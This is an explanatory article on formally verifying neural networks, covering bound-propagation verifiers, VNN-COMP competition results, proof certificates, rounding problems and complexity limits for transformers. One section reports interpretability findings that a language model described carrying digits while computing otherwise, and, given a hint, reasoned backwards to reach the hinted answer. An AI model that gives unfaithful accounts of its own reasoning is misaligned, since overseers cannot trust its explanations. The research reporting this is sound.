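# Formal verification of neural network reasoning, and how far learned representations match their domain

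## What would it mean to certify the reasoning of a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets an exact requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists developed it mainly for hardware and for programs that people write line by line. A neural network is also a program, but a training procedure produces it by adjusting its numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough, and the result is very hard to read. Researchers therefore ask whether proof, or the symbolic checking of individual steps, can guarantee anything about how such a network reasons. They also ask whether the structure inside a trained network matches the structure of its domain, meaning the part of the world, game or theory that the training data come from. The second question matters to the first because proving something about a mechanism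 requires a description of it, and the structure of the domain (the streets of a city, the rules of a board game, the carrying of ones in addition) is the obvious first guess.

### From layers to transformers

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. A layer receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds a list of biases b and applies a fixed activation function f. Its output, f(Ax + b), becomes the next layer's input. Training sets A and b. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are the network's activations. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

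Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two ReLU networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output. The first computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which equals x₁ if x₁ is the larger input and x₂ otherwise. This short argument proves that the network outputs the maximum for all of the infinitely many possible input pairs. The second network, which has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, outputs 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. For −5 and −3, however, all three middle neurons output zero and the network outputs 0.07, although the maximum is −3. Testing only the first three pairs could lead someone to conclude that the network computes a slightly noisy maximum.

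Language models are transformers, a more elaborate design. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and turns each one into a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the later steps using a residual stream, a running total at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its "heads" assigns a weight to every position available to it and copies over a weighted mixture of the information there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network of the kind Bollig describes, applied to each position separately. In a transformer that adds, attention has to bring together the two digits of a column, which sit far apart in the text, before an MLP can combine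 them. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Proofs and tests

A proof needs a specification, the exact statement it must establish. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) writes a specification as a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes acceptable outputs. The network meets the specification if every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. For a network that adds five-digit numbers, the precondition covers all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, and the postcondition requires the output to be the digits of their sum.

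Addition is unusually easy to specify. As Bollig points out, it is very hard to write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. People instead verify properties they can state, such as robustness (a small change to an image does not change its label) or fairness (an applicant's gender does not affect a loan decision). Many of these specifications are local, meaning that they cover only variations on a particular example. Singh and colleagues describe a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car, where the specification requires the same label for every rotation of the photograph up to some angle. That set of images is infinite, but it contains only rotations of one photograph. A global specification, like the one for addition, does not depend on any particular example and gives a stronger guarantee, but it is difficult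 even to formulate one for images or ordinary language.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification for every input in a given set. It is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it certifies every true statement of the kind it handles. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. The best current verifiers for realistic networks are generally sound but incomplete, so a property may hold even when they fail to certify it.

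A test runs the network on a finite sample and counts mistakes. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit additions, and it answered about 99% of questions correctly. By working out how the network added, they predicted that it would fail when a carry has to run through several columns, and experiments confirmed this. In 77778 + 22222, for example, the carry from the units has to pass through four columns that each add up to nine. Only 450,000 of the 10 billion questions have a carry that runs the whole way, so a random test of 10,000 questions would more likely than not include none of them.

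In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fixed the problem by using two-layer models and extra training on the rare cases, and measured accuracy above 99.999%. That is a very good test result, and the mechanism they found gives a reason to believe it. But the figure alone is compatible with tens of thousands of wrong answers among the 10 billion, and it doesn't show where they would be.

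### The function, the mechanism and the written reasoning

"Certifying a network's reasoning" could mean certifying its input-output function, which is the answer it gives to each question, however it gets there. It could mean certifying the internal mechanism, including which activations hold which intermediate results and how later layers combine them. Or it could mean certifying the written reasoning, the steps that a language model prints before or after its answer. Even in two-digit addition, one of these can be correct while another is not.

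*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at somewhere near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using something like a memorised table that gives 5 for 6 and 9. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

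So the output and the written derivation were both mathematically correct. A proof assistant, software such as Lean that uses a small trusted program to check every step of a formal proof, could certify each line of the derivation. But the derivation was not faithful to the computation, because the tracing showed the same two paths and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a different process.

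Their evidence is indirect, because they read the two paths off a replacement network, a more readable network trained to imitate part of the original, and the imitation is imperfect. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did check the digit table by intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations to see how the output changes. The same 6-and-9 component is active when the model completes the year in a certain journal citation, and swapping it for a 9-and-9 component changed the year from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the table affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that nothing resembling a carry happens anywhere else in the model.

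In that exchange the explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written before the answer can also be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes a case where the model, given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model.

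A network can also get the intermediate steps right and still give a wrong answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, the researchers could still extract the correct intermediate sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of their interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month (here June).

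A certificate therefore has to specify what it certifies. A line-by-line check of Claude's derivation would succeed but would show nothing about how Claude got 95. This often does not matter, because a proof about outputs is enough for someone who only wants correct sums. It matters much more when nobody can write a specification for the outputs, as with the dogs, because confidence in an answer then has to come at least partly from confidence in the method.

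### Matching a domain

Here, a domain has structure if it has states and transitions. *World Models*, a 2026 survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, treats a state as a summary of the information needed to predict the future. A transition is a move from one state to the next. The simplest machine with states and transitions is a finite automaton, which has finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them as symbols arrive.

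Column addition from right to left is a finite automaton with two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". At each column, the machine adds the two digits and the current carry, then writes the last digit of the total. It moves to "carry 1" if the total is at least 10, and to "carry 0" otherwise. However long the numbers are, the columns already processed affect the remaining ones only through the carry.

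Addition is harder for a transformer that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit may depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column. Quirke and colleagues found that their two-layer models sort the columns into three classes. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to exactly 9 does only if it receives a carry. Before writing the first digit, the models work out which of the nines produce a carry, starting from the right. The researchers established this partly by replacing the output of individual components with its average and checking which answers became wrong. All fifteen of the two-layer addition models they trained, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits, used the same core algorithm. These networks track the carry in a form suited to writing from left to right. The tracing of Claude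 found no such state, so a network can add correctly without adopting the intermediate states of the textbook method.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define precisely what it means for a network's representations to match its domain. Let w be a situation in the world and m(w) a simplified description of it, such as the list of carries in a sum. The network observes w and computes activations z(w). It contains a model of the world, in their sense, if there is a simple function g for which g(z(w)) = m(w), at least approximately. The function g must be simple, for instance linear, because a sufficiently elaborate g could do the addition itself, and we would then learn nothing about the network from the match. Accuracy is not enough either. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li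 and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game. They limit their definition to states and leave actions for later work. A world model in the fuller sense also matches the domain's transitions, and the network uses it to produce outputs.

A network's activations can contain information about a domain without arranging it in a way that matches the domain's structure, and even if the structure matches, the network may not use the information. Researchers test whether the information is present by training a probe, a small model that reads some fact about the domain from the activations. A successful probe does not show that the network uses that fact. Li and colleagues illustrate this by imagining activations in two parts, one containing a perfect world model and the other containing everything the later layers read. A probe would find the world model, but erasing it would not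 change any output. Showing that the network uses the information therefore requires intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes.

Llama's handling of months shows the difference in a real network. Its activations for the months form a circle, with December next to January, so they contain the calendar's arrangement. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama nevertheless finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, rather than by going halfway round the circle. It gets 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 into February. The researchers showed this by patching, or copying part of the activations from one prompt into another. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to questions about months, about as reliably as it normally answers them. Activations from the August question also pushed ordinary sums towards 14.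 At this stage the model represents 9 and 21 differently, although both lead to September and would have the same position on a twelve-month circle.

The addition involves different circles from the calendar's. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the model as storing a number as a set of remainders, each a position on its own circle. For 17, these are 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10, and 17 on the circle for 100. The model adds on each circle separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related arrangement, a helix, in three mid-sized language models. The evidence that Llama uses its number circles is good but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the answer by moving the number along them, which suggests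 that these features alone may not fully control what the later layers do.

Llama's mistakes also fit the way it adds. For offsets of up to twelve months, it gets 82% of the questions right, and most of its errors come when the answer passes the end of the year. If it moved around the circle of months, going from December to January should be no harder than going from June to July, so someone who had seen only the circle would not have predicted these errors.

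## What can a verifier prove about a network's outputs?

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs. The network meets its specification if no input x in X produces an output f(x) in U. Any input that does is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. For the photograph of a car, X might contain every image that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and U every output in which another label scores at least as high as "car".

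Verifiers usually check one number, the margin, for each wrong label. The margin is the score for "car" minus the score for that label, and the specification holds if every margin stays above zero throughout X. Finding the exact minimum of a margin can be very slow, because the problem is NP-complete and no known algorithm solves every case quickly. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, explains that existing verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. A lower bound above zero proves that the margin is positive throughout X.

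### Intervals, straight lines and splits

A very small network shows how the bounds work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that this holds because y is the distance between the two inputs, which has a maximum of 1, but a verifier has to derive this from the weights.

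Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, carries a range of possible values through each operation. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but the upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the verifier can't certify the specification. The upper bound is loose because the addition allows for both neurons being 1 at the same time, although each is positive only when the other is zero.

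Linear relaxation keeps some of that dependence. It bounds a neuron's output by linear functions of its input, whereas interval propagation uses constants. Let d = x₁ − x₂. Between d = −1 and d = 1, the graph of ReLU(d) never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so h₁ ≤ (d + 1)/2. By the same argument, h₂ ≤ (1 − d)/2. Adding these bounds cancels d and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the specification.

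In general, if a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper bound is the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as a lower bound. If z has the same sign throughout the region, ReLU is already a straight line there and needs no relaxation. The choice of α can greatly affect the result. For example, the true minimum of y − d/2 is 0. Setting α = 0 for both neurons gives a lower bound of only −0.5, but setting α = 0.5 for h₁ and 0 for h₂ gives exactly 0.

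Branch and bound divides a problem into cases and bounds each separately. Here the natural division is by the sign of d. When x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ is zero and h₁ equals d, so even plain interval bounds give y ≤ 1. The other case is symmetrical. Every input falls into at least one of these cases, so 1 is an upper bound for all of X, and the input (1, 0) reaches it.

Relaxation was enough for y without any splitting, but usually it isn't. An example is the output v = h₁ − 2h₃, where h₃ = ReLU(d − 0.5) is a third neuron. As d goes from 0 to 1, v rises to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. The tightest bound that relaxation gives over the whole region is v ≤ 0.75, from combining h₁ ≤ (d + 1)/2 with h₃ ≥ (d − 0.5)/4. After a split on the sign of d, the positive case has h₁ = d exactly, and the lower line h₃ ≥ (d − 0.5)/2 then gives v ≤ 0.5, the true maximum. In the negative case, v is zero.

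| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on v |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Intervals after one split | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 1 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

A real verifier repeats this many times. It sets aside every case whose bound already proves the property, splits the others again, and stops when no cases remain or when it finds a counterexample. Once it has split on every neuron whose sign can vary, a ReLU network is linear in each case, so the verifier can solve each case exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time. But n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so a verifier with a time limit often returns "unknown". If the network has only a few inputs, splitting the input region instead can be faster.

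The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques on graphics processors. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent. The β stands for a method of including the conditions created by splits (such as d ≥ 0) in the linear bounds.

### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

The standard early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that adapts the simplex method from linear programming and splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. They wrote ten specifications for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to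 stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Checking took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The same group later built Marabou, a more general verifier.

ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 47.

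Across the whole regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The year before, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances on a smaller set of benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

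These totals make the field look further along than it is, because almost a third of the 2026 instances involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (2026) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier (2025) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers (2026) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
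| Small vision transformers (2025) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change, so most of its neurons can vary very little. Difficulty depends more on how many neurons can change sign within the input region and how loose the bounds become by the last layer.

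SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes, because it searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples, the same number as α,β-CROWN, but it proved no specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The comparison slightly understates what linear bounds can do, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a basic version of the method could handle. Across the whole track, SuperSimple still solved 1,551 instances.

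Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. The organisers first ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The best result was for a network that labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that the network gives the correct label and keeps it under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but had a lower certified share, 60.3%, at least partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images, compared with 7% for the narrower network. For changes of up to 8 steps, neither version had a certified share above 36%.

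### Transformers and language

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it turns scores into weights using exponentials and a division, so the simple pair of lines no longer applies. The small vision transformers in the table have two or three layers with three attention heads, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the specifications allow each pixel to change by one step out of 255. The 125 proofs are still a decent result, because the designers had filtered out both the easy images and those with known counterexamples. But these networks are far smaller than any current language model.

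Some tools can analyze larger networks that contain transformer components if only a few input numbers vary. In one benchmark, a network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some use a vision transformer, but only five input numbers vary. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 21 instances.

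The nearest thing to a language benchmark is safeNLP, the source of the small sentence classifiers. One of its tasks is recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generate variants of a sentence with the same meaning, use a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. A verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647.

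But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The certificate also doesn't cover a paraphrase that nobody generated if it falls outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. None of the benchmarks described for either year involves a model that writes text.

### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. A counterexample it reports can be checked by running the network on it, but there is usually no comparable check when it reports that no counterexample exists.

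SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers' proofs can be trusted, using networks built to have counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. All 50 of the 2025 instances had a counterexample, so any reported proof was wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall that year, reported proofs for 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, for 18.

The CIFAR-100 results from the same year contradict each other even more clearly. Under the strictest scoring rule, the tool NNV came first with 190 of 200 specifications counted as proved, while α,β-CROWN had 29 accepted counterexamples. At least 19 specifications must therefore have counted as both proved and refuted. When the organisers allowed for tiny differences in the outputs, they marked exactly 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. This may be because NNV's entry included a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.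 In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck. These figures are probably minimums, because a tool loses points only for errors that someone catches.

A verifier can record its reasoning in a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues added these certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Each certificate lists the case splits and gives a set of multipliers for each final case. The multipliers are based on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them gives an obvious contradiction.

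To prove that y never reaches 1.5 in the earlier network when x₁ is at least x₂, the verifier assumes that it does. In this case y = x₁ − x₂, so the assumption is that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5. The input limits are x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0, and adding them gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. Together these imply 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. All the multipliers here are 1. The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover every possibility and then do this arithmetic for each case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or why it chose those splits. On ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues produced certificates in almost all cases, with little overhead.

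Certification has gone furthest for binarised networks, in which weights and activations take only two values, such as +1 and −1. Each neuron compares a count with a threshold, so the network translates into a logical formula that a solver can handle without approximation. Jiong Yang, Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a solver and a proof checker designed for these constraints. They obtained fully certified answers for 99% of questions about whether a counterexample exists, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. For the harder problem of estimating how many inputs violate a specification, the figures were 86% and 4%.

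Binarised networks can be accurate without being robust. One in VNN-COMP recognises German traffic signs with 96% accuracy, but of the 45 traffic-sign specifications in 2025, α,β-CROWN refuted 43 and proved none.

VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for proofs, so most of its results depend on trust in the tools and on the absence of a known counterexample. The organisers described requiring certificates as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

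### Real numbers and machine numbers

Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different network from the one that runs, because most verification methods treat weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation.

A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a computer. Consider a network that computes y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every positive x, so y is provably at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. But standard 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16,777,216 are spaced two apart, so the computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216, and y is 0 for every input in that range. Training is unlikely to produce weights like these, although someone could plant them deliberately.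 In ordinary networks, the rounding errors are much smaller and matter mainly when an output is very close to the bound being proved.

The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness. An upper bound that should be slightly above 1.5 could round down to 1.5 and make a false specification look true. Some verifiers prevent this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers this protection when it runs on a CPU.

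The order of operations also affects rounding, so the same network can compute slightly different functions on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026 the organisers responded by fixing the software used to check counterexamples, and they now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise other tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this is a compromise, and that borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation.

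A certificate checker that uses exact fractions can rule out rounding errors in the verifier, but the proof still covers only the idealised network unless it also accounts for rounding when the network runs. Fully binarised networks largely avoid this problem because counting +1s and −1s involves only whole numbers.

### Outputs and methods

Most of the specifications in VNN-COMP are local, and many of the regions are very small. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A certified share of 66% means that 66% of the images in a particular test set have a proof, and a new photograph needs its own proof. Robustness also doesn't imply that the network recognises anything, because a network that labels every image "car" is perfectly robust, so the certified shares above count only images that the network labels correctly.

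Some specifications are global or nearly so. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of flight conditions, and the cersyve benchmark tests whether a controller's safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 cersyve instances and refuted the other six. Specifications this broad are feasible partly because the systems have only two to six state variables and engineers can write down what safety means for them.

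Even with a global specification, two networks that compute the same function either both satisfy it or both violate it, however different they are inside. A tool called ReluSplitter uses this to create hard benchmarks. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more neurons that can change sign, which makes the proof harder to find. Likewise, a proof that a model adds correctly would hold whether the model carries ones or, like Claude, uses two parallel paths.

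A verifier bounds the values of every neuron on the way to the output, but those bounds don't show what a neuron represents. Specifications can also cover internal activations. For instance, one could require that a certain neuron in an addition model is positive exactly when a column produces a carry. The verifier could try to prove this like any other property, but someone would first have to work out which neuron to specify.

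## Which guarantees are out of reach?

A guarantee can be out of reach because no computer could work it out, or because nobody can state the property in terms a verifier accepts. Better hardware and algorithms help with some cases of the first problem and almost none of the second.

### Why ReLU networks are hard

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

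Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, explain why deciding whether any allowed input gives an unsafe output is in NP. Branch and bound splits each ReLU neuron into two cases. Once every neuron has been assigned a case, linear programming can find an unsafe input for those cases, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. A list of cases is therefore enough evidence to check a "yes" answer. Finding the right list is difficult because every extra neuron can double the number of lists. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, a computer can solve the whole problem in polynomial time by trying every list.

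Guy Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, had used the unsafe input as the evidence. But they gave no limit on how many digits such an input might need, so checking it could in principle take too long. Sälzer and Lange's argument supplies that limit. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

That half starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Bollig uses the example (X₁ or X₂ or X₃), (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄). If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can evaluate each clause with its own neuron. For the first clause, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 0 when all three inputs are 0, and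 1 otherwise. The network uses 1 − x for "not x", then adds up the three clause values.

To exclude inputs such as 0.4, the network also computes ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An output counts as unsafe if the sum is 3 and all these extra values are zero. Some input produces an unsafe output exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s makes all three clauses true. One such assignment is x₂ = x₃ = 1 with the other two variables at 0. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3SAT problem quickly, and hence every problem in NP.

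Sälzer and Lange found that verification stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, or with weights and biases that take only three values. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) strengthens the single-layer result by showing that it is hard to prove that a single output never exceeds a threshold, whichever threshold and input region are chosen, as long as the region has some volume.

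A short counterexample is enough to show that a network violates a specification, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to exclude exponentially many cases. Most computer scientists doubt that every problem in NP has short evidence for its "no" answers. If they are right, some true specifications have no short proof of any kind, and proof certificates like Marabou's can't always be small, however good the verifier becomes.

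The NP-completeness theorem concerns the hardest cases. It means we can't expect a verification method that is always fast, but α,β-CROWN still settles every ACAS Xu instance. The networks that the proof builds from 3SAT problems are very different from trained ones.

No one knows whether a general method exists for verifying networks with smooth activation functions. Bollig describes a specification language for networks that can use ReLU, a logarithmic version of it, and the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. An algorithm that decides every statement in this language exists only if one exists for arithmetic on the real numbers with the exponential function. Whether that second algorithm exists is a problem Alfred Tarski raised, and it is still open.

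### Texts of any length

The problem is harder for transformers than for ReLU networks, because a transformer can read texts of different lengths while a ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a whole text and either accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They ask whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many verification tasks include this question. For example, proving that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value requires showing that it accepts no text that breaks this rule.

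The problem is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every member of the class. These transformers calculate with exact numbers and use hardmax attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight.

The proof uses tiles. A tiling problem gives some types of tile and rules about which may lie beside or above each other, and asks whether any finite triangle of tiles, of whatever size, follows the rules and has the required first and last tiles. A text can describe such a triangle by listing its tiles row by row. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct a four-layer transformer that checks the description:

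1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
2. In the third layer, attention heads look up the next tile in the same row and the tile in the same column of the next row, and the layer checks both pairs against the rules.
3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position and accepts if there were no violations.

This transformer accepts a text exactly when the text describes a valid tiling. But no algorithm can decide whether a valid tiling exists, because the rows can represent the successive states of a computer's memory, and such an algorithm could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A computer trying longer and longer texts would eventually find an accepted one if any existed, but otherwise it would search forever.

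Real models have a maximum text length, which makes the problem decidable, since a computer can in principle check every possible text. This is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

The formal difficulty of the bounded problem depends on how the bound is written, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description. If the description gives the bound n as a row of n marks, the problem is NP-complete. In binary, a bound of a million takes only 20 digits, so the texts can be exponentially longer than the description. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME, the class in which checking the evidence may take exponential time. The search is the same in both versions, but mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXPTIME-complete problems. They widely believe the same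 of NP-complete problems but have not proved it.

The problem is also decidable, even for texts of any length, when the transformer uses fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits. Attention can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long accepted text must contain pieces that can be removed without changing the result. A transformer that accepts at least one text therefore accepts one of at most exponential length. The problem is still NEXPTIME-hard when positions can be encoded in any way, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange call sound and complete automatic reasoning about such transformers practically intractable.

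### What the theorems leave possible

The undecidability theorem rules out a method that is automatic, sound and complete for the whole class. It still allows an incomplete verifier, which can return "unknown", or a proof about one particular transformer. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every ordinary program whether it meets its specification, yet *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) already cited seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically proven to meet its specification. However, the people who wrote seL4 knew what each part was for, whereas training a network doesn't tell us what its parts are for.

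Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that the undecidability does not depend on hardmax, which was still unclear in 2024. Two softmax layers are enough, even if the transformer has no information about the order of the tokens. Such a transformer can still test polynomial relations between the counts of different tokens. For instance, it could accept a text only if the number of a's squared is one more than twice the number of b's squared. A text with three a's and two b's passes, since 9 = 8 + 1. Deciding whether any text passes is equivalent to deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm solves it for all equations. For a single softmax layer, the question was still open in September 2026, according to *Checking Leakage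 Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026).

The softmax result requires numbers whose precision can grow with the text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives the strongest result for fixed precision. In its model, each position copies information from exactly one other position, and this choice can be restricted to earlier positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory and, under standard assumptions, takes doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

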